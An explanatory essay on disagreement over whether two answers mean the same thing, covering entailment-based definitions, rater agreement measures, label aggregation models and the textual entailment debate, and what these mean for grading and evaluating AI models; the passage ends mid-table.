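# Disagreement about whether two answers mean the same thing, and its effect on AI evaluation

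## What it means for two answers to mean the same thing

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seldom word an answer exactly as the person testing them would. Anyone who evaluates them must therefore repeatedly decide whether two pieces of text say the same thing for the purpose at hand. This is an equivalence judgment, and a person or a program can make it. Most of these judgments are easy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". It is harder to say whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", both asked by users of the question-and-answer site Quora, are the same question.

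Four raters (people who label items for a dataset) scored this pair -1, -3, 5 and 4 on a scale from -5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases). The scores come from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition in predicting how people will disagree. The raters also had to briefly explain each score, so careless clicking is an unlikely cause of the split. This is a contested pair, meaning one where competent and attentive raters disagree about whether the two texts are equivalent.

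Suppose a dataset needs a single label from these four scores. Their mean is 1.25, a weak yes, but every score is more than two points away from it. Counting positive against negative scores gives a two-to-two tie. A fifth rater would break the tie, but the label would then depend on who that rater was.

That dependence is quite strong here. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores that the same four people gave to 500 pairs of questions. Two raters' scores differ by 1.52 to 4.17 points on average, depending on which two are compared. One rater gives low scores 59.2% of the time, and another gives high scores 79.2% of the time. If both papers list the raters in the same order, these are the two who gave the alien pair -3 and 5. Some of the gap between those two scores would then come from one rater being habitually stricter than the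 other, though this would not show which rater has the better standard.

### Entailment in one direction and in two

A standard way to make the question more precise starts from entailment. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) uses a definition in which one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. A paraphrase conveys the same or almost the same information as another text in different words, so paraphrase is roughly entailment in both directions.

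In symbols, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the meanings of the two texts, written as logical formulas, and let B be the background knowledge that speakers share. The first text entails the second when φ₁ and B together logically imply φ₂:

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂

The texts are paraphrases when (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁ holds as well.

Whether two answers mean the same thing depends partly on the background knowledge in B. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails that the Mona Lisa is his work if B contains the rule that whatever people paint is their work. The reverse entailment also requires the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, because some works, such as symphonies, are not painted. A reader who knows this fact will make the inference without noticing. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it can be unclear whether such a fact belongs in B, and that it may then be unclear whether two texts are paraphrases.

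The test extends to questions. A simple version for yes-or-no questions compares what a "yes" to each would commit the speaker to. A person can see an alien craft cross the sky without seeing its crew, or meet an alien on foot without seeing a craft. Neither "yes" implies the other, so by this standard the rater who gave the alien pair -3 has the better case. But someone collecting stories about extraterrestrials would probably want much the same replies to either question, and on that reading a 4 or a 5 is reasonable too.

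Suppose the question is when the Second World War ended, the stored answer is "September 1945", and the model answers "1945". The stored answer entails the model's, but a war that ended in 1945 could have ended in May, as the war in Europe did. The pair therefore fails the two-way test, though many people would accept either answer. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give a similar example from news writing, in which an editor shortens a sentence and drops the day of a court hearing. The long version entails the short one, but the two are not strictly paraphrases. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes less specific answers like these among the correct answers that a comparison with a stored answer can miss.

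Researchers also err by being too generous about which answers are equivalent. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning. The two don't always mean the same thing, because "Poland" can also refer to the modern country, though they may well be equivalent as answers to this particular question.

Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) point out in *What's Mine becomes Yours* that full equivalence usually holds only for practically identical strings, so most work on paraphrase settles for approximate equivalence. But people can disagree about whether two texts are approximately equivalent. Wegmann and colleagues trained raters for 15 minutes and then showed them exchanges from news interviews. In one, a guest says "Maybe the money will help" and the host replies "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of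 20 raters called the reply a paraphrase. It can mean roughly what the guest meant, or it can mean that the money will do neither good nor harm.

Whether a model judges two sentences to mean the same thing can depend on the term used in the question. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small model of that year, on sentence pairs that were paraphrases by construction. The model wrongly answered no for 9.0% of the pairs when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", and for 34.7% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent".

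### What an equivalence relation requires

Mathematicians use "equivalence" in a stricter sense. An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a) and transitive (if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c). Such a relation sorts any collection into groups that do not overlap, which makes it possible to count distinct answers. Two-way logical entailment has all three properties as long as B stays fixed.

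Human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing need not be reflexive, symmetric or transitive. Reflexivity can fail when a sentence has two readings. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis mention a bomb that exploded near "the French bank". If one reader thinks of a lender and another of a riverside, the sentence does not match itself. Symmetry fails whenever a rule favours one side. For example, the instructions in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) let an answer pass if it contains the correct answer along with other material that does not conflict with it. If the two texts were swapped, the short one would not pass, because it lacks most of what the long one contains. The same instructions accept numbers that are "very close", which breaks transitivity because small differences can add up along a chain until its two ends are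 far apart.

### Where evaluation relies on the judgment

Four common procedures depend on equivalence judgments.

Grading is the most familiar case. A grader is any procedure that decides whether an answer matches the stored correct answer, called the reference answer. The grader is now often a language model, known as an LLM judge. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to mark an answer correct if it matches the reference or is "otherwise equivalent".

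Developers can also use a grader's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. The grader then serves as a verifier, and training makes the model more likely to give whatever answers the verifier accepts.

Removing duplicates means deciding which items in a collection repeat each other. As New explains in *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, Quora published its question pairs to encourage work on this problem because its users kept posting the same question in different words.

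Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty often start by sampling several answers to one question and grouping those that mean the same thing. If the answers fall into many groups, the model is probably unsure. Semantic entropy is one score that measures how spread out the answers are across these groups.

### Gold labels and soft labels

Each of these procedures usually needs one verdict per pair, but raters may give several. Dataset builders usually resolve this with a gold label, a single label that later users treat as correct. They choose it by majority vote or by having the raters talk until they agree. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers measured an LLM judge against that consensus.

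Annotators cannot always settle their disagreements through discussion. Michail and colleagues had a semantics expert and a student independently label 338 pairs of very similar sentences. The two disagreed on 56 pairs and could not resolve 13 of them. The researchers labelled all 13 "not a paraphrase", reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they do not. This is a sensible way to finish a dataset, but the gold labels for those 13 pairs look the same as the rest.

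The Quora pairs show the problem this creates for later users. A copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, labels each pair with a single 0 or 1. One pair labeled 1 matches "How did you feel on your first date?" with a longer version that also asks when the date was. Bui, Luong and Nguyen (2021) warn that some labels in the collection are wrong, and this may be one of them. It may equally be the considered view of a lenient rater, and a user can't tell which from the label alone.

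A gold label that rests on one person's vote is fragile, because asking more people can change it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected new votes on items that each had a single label, in a task where raters decide whether a sentence follows from a picture. Under the new majority, 69.33% of the items first labelled "entailment" kept that label, as did 82.67% of those first labelled "contradiction". These percentages may not carry over to text pairs, since pictures leave room for doubts that text pairs do not.

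A soft label records the share of raters who chose each possible label. For the alien pair, it is 0.25 at each of -3, -1, 4 and 5. For the interview exchange about money, it is 0.45 "paraphrase" and 0.55 "not". With four raters, each share must be a multiple of 0.25, so a soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate of the shares a larger panel would produce.

### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting either kind of label, researchers normally report how well the raters agreed. The obvious measure is the percentage of items they labeled the same way, but it can be very misleading.

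Suppose two raters judge the same ten pairs of answers. Each calls nine pairs "same" and one "different", but they disagree about which pair is different. They agree on the other eight, so raw agreement is 0.80. If each rater instead assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "same" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would say "different" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Expected agreement would be 0.82, slightly more than the raters achieved.

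Cohen's kappa builds this comparison into one number. As Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set it out, kappa divides the agreement found beyond chance by the agreement that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so these raters did a little worse than chance, even though they agreed on eight pairs out of ten. The only informative thing each rater did was to single out one pair, and they chose different pairs. If they had chosen the same one, kappa would have been 1.

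Real data can be just as lopsided. In one task Artstein describes, raters mark the places in a text where a gene changes its name, about 200 of more than 19,000 words and symbols. Two raters who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98% of the text contains no name change. High raw agreement means more when the labels are more evenly mixed. When people checked the automatic grading in *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, they agreed with it on 184 of 200 answers, or 92.0%, and kappa was 0.802. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of only about 60%.

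Basic kappa handles only two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha has neither limit. To calculate it, the average distance between two scores for the same item is divided by the average distance between two scores drawn from the whole pool, whatever their item or rater, and the result is subtracted from 1. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that this works for any number of raters, allows missing scores, and leaves the choice of distance open. For plain "same" and "different" labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For a numerical scale, it can be the squared difference, so on the alien pair, scores of 5 and 4 have a distance of 1, and scores of 5 and -3 have a distance of 64. On the ten imaginary pairs, alpha is about -0.06 instead of -0.11 because it includes a correction for small samples.

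An alpha is hard to interpret without its distance function, because the choice of distance can change the result. For one small table of scores, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if he treats the numbers as names, but 0.849 if he treats them as points on an evenly spaced scale.

Neither coefficient shows why raters disagree. Wegmann and colleagues had raters label 100 interview exchanges, including the one about money. On average, a rater matched the majority of the other raters 71% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.32. They attribute the low alpha to exchanges where either label is plausible, but careless raters could have produced the same number. Artstein and Poesio write that inconsistent labels may mean that some raters are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the data. A line of research that includes work by Leonardelli and colleagues adds a third possibility, that people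 read the texts differently even though neither the raters nor the scheme is at fault.

There are three views of what to do with the alien pair. The first is that it has one correct label, and raters who chose another made a mistake. The second is that "do these mean the same?" is too vague to have a right answer until someone specifies what the judgment is for. The third is that the spread of ratings from -3 to 5 is itself the finding, and a dataset should keep it.

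## The view that every pair has one correct label

If the alien pair has one correct label, at least two of its four raters chose the wrong one and gave a written reason for it. People who hold this view don't find that strange, because raters get tired, skip words, misunderstand instructions and contradict themselves. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, recall a project in which people marked metaphors in texts and took back some of their own markings when they looked again four to eight weeks later. Some raters are also habitually stricter or more lenient than others, as among the Quora raters, which adds to the disagreement.

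Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use the word "noise" for unwanted variation that hides the true label. They trace it to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors by raters or organisers. If all disagreement were of this kind, it would come from the labelling process, not the pair, and the sensible response would be to remove it.

### Pooling several raters

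The simplest remedy is to ask more people. Say each rater labels a pair correctly with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The majority of three raters is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five raters the figure rises to 0.94, and with nine to 0.98.

The classic evidence that this works outside arithmetic comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to label items that experts had already labelled. In one task, the workers judged whether one sentence entailed another. Ten workers judged each of 800 pairs, and all 8,000 judgments cost $8. Their majority vote matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of pairs in different parts of the collection.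 Nine out of ten workers also voted against a mistaken expert label that treated "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. In another task, rating the emotions in news headlines, the average of four workers tracked the experts' scores about as well as a single expert did.

The entailment result, though, shows little about what pooling does to a disputed pair like the alien one. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman list this collection among those whose builders removed disputed items from the test data, so the workers matched the experts on pairs that already had a settled answer.

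Pooling can also make labels less accurate. If a pair is so misleading that each rater has only a 0.4 chance of getting it right, the majority of five is right with probability 0.32. This can easily happen when laypeople rate technical material. A layperson may not know, for example, that "The lowest level of code made up of 0s and 1s" and "binary instructions used by the cpu" both describe machine code. The pair comes from *PARADE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 10,182 pairs of computer science definitions. Its raters were 40 computer science students, because people without the training did poorly.

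### Estimating the truth and the raters together

A majority vote gives a strict rater and a lenient one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Researchers still use their model. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for instance, applies it to panels of LLM judges.

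Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, set out its parts. Every item has a true label z that nobody sees. A prior π gives the share of items with each true label. Every rater j has an error table θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that this rater answers l when the truth is k. The model also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, raters err independently. Bayes' rule then turns a set of votes y₁, y₂, … into a probability for each possible truth:

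P(z = k | votes) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Take three raters who are all somewhat lenient. Each says "same" for 90% of pairs that really are the same, but also for 30% of pairs that are different. Half of all pairs are the same, so the prior is 0.5 for each label and cancels out. Two raters say "same" and one says "different". If the pair is the same, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is different, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability that the pair is the same is therefore

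0.081 / (0.081 + 0.063) = 0.081 / 0.144 ≈ 0.56

A two-to-one majority has moved the estimate from 0.50 to only 0.56. The other possible votes are much more informative:

| Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" | Probability that the pair is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.003 |

The two votes carry different weight because these raters are lenient. A "same" multiplies the odds that the pair is the same by three (0.9 / 0.3), while a "different" divides them by seven (0.7 / 0.1), because lenient raters rarely call a pair different when it is the same. The result also depends on the prior. If only a fifth of all pairs were the same, the two-to-one vote for "same" would leave a probability of 0.24, and the model would favor "different" despite the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give a similar case with three unequally reliable raters,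 in which the label with two of the three votes has a probability of 0.11.

In practice nobody knows the error tables in advance, so the procedure alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the labels. The documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program that fits the model, describes the two steps. It helps to start from a rough guess at each label, such as the share of votes it received. One step fills in the tables as if the current guesses were true. A pair with a 0.56 chance of being the same counts as 0.56 of a "same" pair and 0.44 of a "different" pair in every rater's table. The average of these chances over all pairs becomes the new prior. The other step puts the new tables and prior into Bayes' rule to recalculate the labels. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, a method Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

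The model can correct for raters who are habitually strict or lenient. It can give little weight to a high score from the most lenient Quora rater and more weight to that person's low scores. Someone who clicks at random has an error table with identical rows, so their votes don't affect the estimated label. Snow and colleagues tested a version that measured each worker's errors against expert labels, and it raised accuracy on the entailment pairs by an average of four percentage points over plain voting.

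Passonneau and Carpenter used the full model to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 crowd workers labeling each sentence. For 42 of 45 words, at least 80% of the resulting labels had a probability above 0.99, although agreement among trained students had an alpha below 0.50 on 20 of those words. Each label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from the students.

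Those probabilities are conditional on the model, however, and the model assumes that one label is true. Suppose 25 of the lenient raters above split 18 to 7 in favour of "same". If the pair were the same, about 22 or 23 would be expected to say "same", and if it were different, about seven or eight. Eighteen fits neither case well, but it fits "different" so much worse that the formula gives a probability of 0.998 for "same". The calculation can therefore give near certainty even when careful people continue to disagree.

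Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. LLM judges may have the same prompt or the same weaknesses and so fail together, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attempts to model. If ten judges all misread an answer in the same way, their labels provide little more evidence than one judge's. Much the same is true of people who work from the same unclear instruction.

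### Adjudicators, attention checks and outlying raters

Many projects send disagreements to an adjudicator, usually a more experienced person who makes an independent judgment or leads a discussion. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses a similar arrangement with LLM judges. Two judges compare an answer with the reference answer, and a third votes only if they disagree. The outcome is the same as if all three had voted every time, because two matching votes are already a majority. On one set of factual questions, the combination had a kappa of 0.927 with the majority of three human raters, compared with 0.738 to 0.833 for the individual judges. But if the first two judges make the same mistake, the third is not used and the mistake remains.

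Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. The survey included an attention check, a question with an obvious answer mixed in with the real ones, and the researchers excluded the six participants who failed it. The remaining 80 had been trained on the task and had evidently read it, but their agreement was still low (alpha = 0.21). Inattention can't account for much of that disagreement, though the questions were hard ones, chosen because two automatic classifiers disagreed about them.

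Dataset builders can also discard raters who differ too much from the rest. He et al. had three students score each pair of definitions from 0 (not equivalent) to 3 (completely equivalent), with written criteria for each score, and counted 2 and 3 as paraphrases. They treated the majority verdict as correct and measured each rater's agreement with it, finding an average kappa of 0.65. Two raters fell below 0.4, and the researchers gave those raters' items to the five best raters to relabel.

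This is reasonable if the two raters were careless. But the test can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with an unpopular standard, since both depart from the majority. It also doesn't guarantee good labels. In one pair from the collection, one text describes how the solution to a linear programming problem changes "as the problem data are modified", and the other describes how changes in the problem's "coefficients" affect the solution. The pair is labeled "non-paraphrase", and He and colleagues call the two cases fundamentally different. Yet the data of such a problem consist largely of its coefficients, so another expert could easily call the two texts equivalent.

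Removing people also throws away information. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited set of known answers was usually better used to correct the errors of a whole panel of LLM judges than to drop the less accurate ones. A possible explanation, based on Dawid and Skene's model, is that a biased judge is still useful if the bias is known.

### The need for one number

Defenders of a single label also argue on practical grounds that a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) has to produce a score, and a training run has to reward or penalise each answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that test labels should therefore be reliably correct. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would probably say no, but some pedants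 and regulators have said yes. If a benchmark has many items like this, a model can learn from the training examples how raters usually vote. It may then outscore any individual person who answers honestly, and people may mistake this for superhuman understanding.

A test whose labels anyone can dispute can't show that a model has failed. By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the remaining misses were commonly blamed on bad labels. To check this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected bad labels and removed badly written questions. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 and relabelled one. Bad labels and questions explained more than half of the apparent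 failures on most of the benchmarks, but some failures were real. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one over 85% of the time. Without the cleaning, those errors would have been easy to dismiss as faults in the test.

Bad labels can also hide differences between models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded physics benchmarks. In three sets drawn from public sources, they blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of 152 audited cases and the model for the other four. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 47.28% and Fable 5 47.03%. After the corrections they scored 78.66% and 75.65%, so the gap grew from a quarter of a percentage point to three points.

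This is good evidence for checking labels, at least in subjects where experts can work out the answer, but it isn't evidence that every pair has a correct label. The need for a correct label doesn't mean that one exists. Producing a number doesn't strictly require a single label either. A grader could give 0.45 for the interview exchange about money, and a training run could use that as a reward. But a developer could then no longer treat every point below full marks as a failure by the model.

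### Pairs that stay split

Every method above assumes there is a true label to find. Kraus and Kroll state this assumption explicitly and accept it only for some tasks. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll want to keep the disagreement. They place tasks such as image classification between these two, because good guidelines can define such tasks fairly well but still leave room for reasonable differences. Equivalence judgments seem to belong in this middle group too.

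They advise reducing the noise first, with pilot rounds, practice questions, short sessions and clear instructions, and then taking the remaining disagreement more seriously. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at UCLA wrote such detailed rules for rating violence on television that their raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

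When careful raters still disagree, a defender of the single label can leave the pair out of the test. Bowman and Dahl describe this as the simplest policy, since recording how opinion divides takes many more judgments per item. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would use hard items to develop theories of language but not to test programs, because current theory can't determine the items' correct labels. The items could return to the test if the theory improves. This position is sensible, but it limits the claim that a correct label can be found now to the pairs that remain in the test.

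Leaving out the pairs on which raters disagree doesn't remove all the doubtful ones. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman imagine two raters who agree on 900 of 1,000 items. If raters always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones, the 100 disagreements imply that they also agreed by chance on about 100 other hard items. At 95% confidence, the number could be as high as 125, or 13.8% of the 900 agreed items. Two equally good programs could then differ by as many as 35 correct answers through luck alone. A third rater would cut the doubtful share to about 7.7%.

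Some recent projects flag uncertain items instead. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites HLE-Verified, which sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain ones. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed an item only if all three judges found a significant problem with it. Items that divided the judges stayed in, whereas Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would exclude an item whose label divided the raters.

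Dropping a pair is only possible in a test, though. When two Quora users post the two alien questions, the site has to merge them or show both.

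## The view that the question must be made precise first

Whether Quora should merge the two alien questions depends on what the merger is for. It would suit someone collecting stories about extraterrestrials, but someone curious about spacecraft would have to read through encounters that don't involve any. On this view, all four raters may have been right, each answering a different question about the pair. If so, asking more people would only show which of these questions raters most often have in mind.

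### Philosophers' doubts about synonymy

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two expressions have exactly the same meaning. Goodman began with the idea that two words have the same meaning if they apply to the same things. This fails for "centaur" and "unicorn", which both apply to nothing yet differ in meaning. Goodman therefore also compared longer phrases containing the words. Some pictures are centaur pictures but not unicorn pictures, so "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture" apply to different things, which Goodman counted as a difference in meaning between "centaur" and "unicorn".

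The remedy also makes every other pair of words differ in meaning. Someone who writes "a sofa that is not a couch" has written a description of a sofa, not of a couch, so "sofa description" and "couch description" apply to different things. The same construction works for any two words. The example is contrived, and one may doubt that a phrase nobody uses can make two words differ in meaning. Goodman concludes that when people say two terms mean the same, they usually indicate only that the terms are similar enough for the conversation they are having, and some conversations require more similarity than others.

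Two years later W. V. Quine asked in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* what could make "bachelor" and "unmarried man" synonymous. A dictionary doesn't settle it, because its editors only report how people already use the words. Another test is whether each term can replace the other in any true sentence without making it false. But if every creature with a heart also has kidneys, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" will pass this test in a language that can only describe how things are. The test separates them only if the language also has sentences about what must be so, such as "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried". Quine thought nobody could explain this kind of necessity without already relying on synonymy.

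The one exception Quine allowed was a new term introduced purely as an abbreviation, which is synonymous with the longer expression because its inventor made it so. A published rule for equivalence judgments works similarly, since two answers match if they meet the condition somebody set.

Grice and Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people must be responding to a real distinction, because they largely agree about which expressions mean the same, even when the examples are new to them. This is a good reply for "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but it is less helpful for pairs that people disagree about.

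In practice, people use a looser standard, which *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) calls "quasi-paraphrase": expressions that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. The paper lists 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases, including replacing a specific term with a general one, changing the tense, and replacing a number with one close to it. The list helps people recognise such changes, but not decide when one alters the meaning too much. For example, shortening "September 1945" to "1945" replaces a specific term with a general one, but this matters only if someone needs the month.

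### Raters who answer different questions

Some raters who disagree seem to be answering different questions. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), one radiologist labelled pairs of medical statements that another had produced. The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which raters decide whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The two radiologists disagreed mostly over whether the second statement was "definitely true" or "maybe true". One would consider what is generally true, while the other would consider further assumptions. Both are reasonable ways for a doctor to think, and more medical training would probably not have removed the difference.

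*Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar conflict in SICK, a collection of 9,927 sentence pairs derived from picture captions. One of its examples asks whether "The woman is cutting a tomato" entails "The woman is slicing a tomato". A logician would say no, because she might be cutting it into squares. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues expect most people to say yes from common sense, though some might say no.

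Raters may also make different assumptions about what the texts refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same sinking. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) uses this example to explain the design of SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders gave workers a photo's caption and asked them to write others that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same photo, so everyone knew that the two sentences concerned one scene. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) treats disagreement caused by missing instructions of this kind as a separate class, covering cases where raters must guess whether two sentences concern the same person or time.

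Sometimes the missing detail is the intended reader. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) proposed that one text entails another relative to a group if a typical member of the group would be justified in inferring the second from the first. A chemist can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", and the reverse. Most other people can't, because they don't know that the name and the formula refer to the same compound. Korman and colleagues first tried a definition based on people in general, but found good reasons both for and against counting this pair as entailment, depending on whether they had chemists in mind.

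Some cases are unclear because of the text rather than the instruction. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, discuss the sentences "Look, there's a legend here" and "See, there is a well known hero here". Of 100 raters, 57 chose entailment, 42 neutral and one contradiction. A legend can be a famous person, an old story or the key to a map. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes detecting such ambiguities, writing out each reading and judging the readings separately. This should work for the legend pair, but it wouldn't settle the tomato pair, where the sentences are clear enough and the dispute is over how certain the inference has to be.

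### The dispute over the entailment task

Researchers have argued about whether to define these judgments more closely since 2005, when the first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge took place. Programs in this competition had to decide whether one text follows from another. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the guidelines for the challenge's raters. The second text had to follow fully from the first, but raters were also to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)", and they had to decide for themselves what counted as very probable.

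Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, wanted the organisers to specify which inferences counted. They included what the words guarantee, as when "Bill murdered John" entails that Bill killed him. They also included what an author takes for granted, as when writing "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits the author to Bush having been right. A third kind was what an author normally suggests but can take back. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that the speaker read it, unless the speaker adds "but I decided to go play tennis instead". They allowed some common knowledge, such as Baghdad being in Iraq, but wanted the organisers to define it more explicitly.

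The organisers wanted the competition to test understanding of language, so a program shouldn't fail because it lacked some fact about the world. Yet they expected such knowledge in some items and not in others. They accepted that a text about "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease" entails that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for the disease. But they rejected the inference from a text about Nirvana's "Teen Spirit" that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. A program could get one of these items wrong by treating them alike.

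Another of their examples concerns equivalence directly. They argue that "The report catalogues 10 missed opportunities" and "The report lists 10 missed opportunities" differ in meaning, but that people can sometimes use either, because both entail that, according to the report, there were ten missed opportunities. So two raters could agree about everything these sentences mean and still disagree about whether to call them equivalent.

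Christopher Manning disagreed. A 2006 talk abstract, *Robust Textual Inference*, describes the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that Manning thought the task should feel natural to people without training, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice. An expert's list of permitted inferences could omit some of these.

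MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, a dissertation that Manning supervised, shows why the informal definition is attractive. Someone searching for "people demonstrating against free trade" would want a document about protesters who "chanted slogans opposing the agreement to drop trade barriers", whether or not a logician would accept the match. On the 2005 test, one program that translated sentences into logic found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. MacCartney adds that human judges using the informal definition still agreed on the great majority of items.

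These points are weaker against Zaenen and colleagues than they seem. Their scheme accepts suggestions and some background knowledge, so it does not require strict logic. The high agreement is also less impressive because the builders had removed disputed items from the test data. Manning's side has the better case on usefulness, because people who use a search engine will not have read the guidelines.

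Neither side won the argument outright. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a choice between precise definitions, which may be impractical, and natural judgments, which may be ill-defined. They note that later datasets have mostly favoured natural judgments. Zhou and colleagues, who support Manning's position, accept that people making natural judgments disagree on some pairs, but argue that imposing a definition to settle those pairs would defeat the purpose of asking for such judgments.

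### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions that fit this dispute. Raters given prescriptive instructions apply one stated standard, whatever their own opinion, while raters given descriptive instructions report their own opinion. A prescriptive version of the tomato question would be "Answer yes only if she could not be cutting it in any other way," and a descriptive version would be "Would you say that she is slicing it?"

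How to treat a disagreement depends on the raters' instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, either somebody has misapplied the standard or the standard has a gap, and the dataset's builders can try to find out which. Under descriptive instructions, raters may see the matter differently, and being outvoted doesn't make a rater wrong. Röttger and colleagues advise builders to choose one approach in advance. In their experiment on hate speech, raters who received a detailed standard agreed far more than raters who gave their own views, so a standard can make labels more consistent. However, raters can also apply a poor standard consistently.

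A rater may take "Do these answers mean the same thing?" as a request to apply the ordinary meaning of "same" or to give an opinion.

### One pair of answers under three criteria

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the library closes on Friday. The reference answer is "At 5 p.m." and the model answers "At 5 p.m., but last entry is at 4:30." Here are three criteria that a rater could reasonably apply:

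| Criterion | What the rater asks | Are the answers equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | Does each answer follow from the other? | No. The model's answer entails the reference answer, but nobody could infer the time of last entry from "At 5 p.m." |
| Same fact in reply to this question | Do both answers give the same closing time? | Yes |
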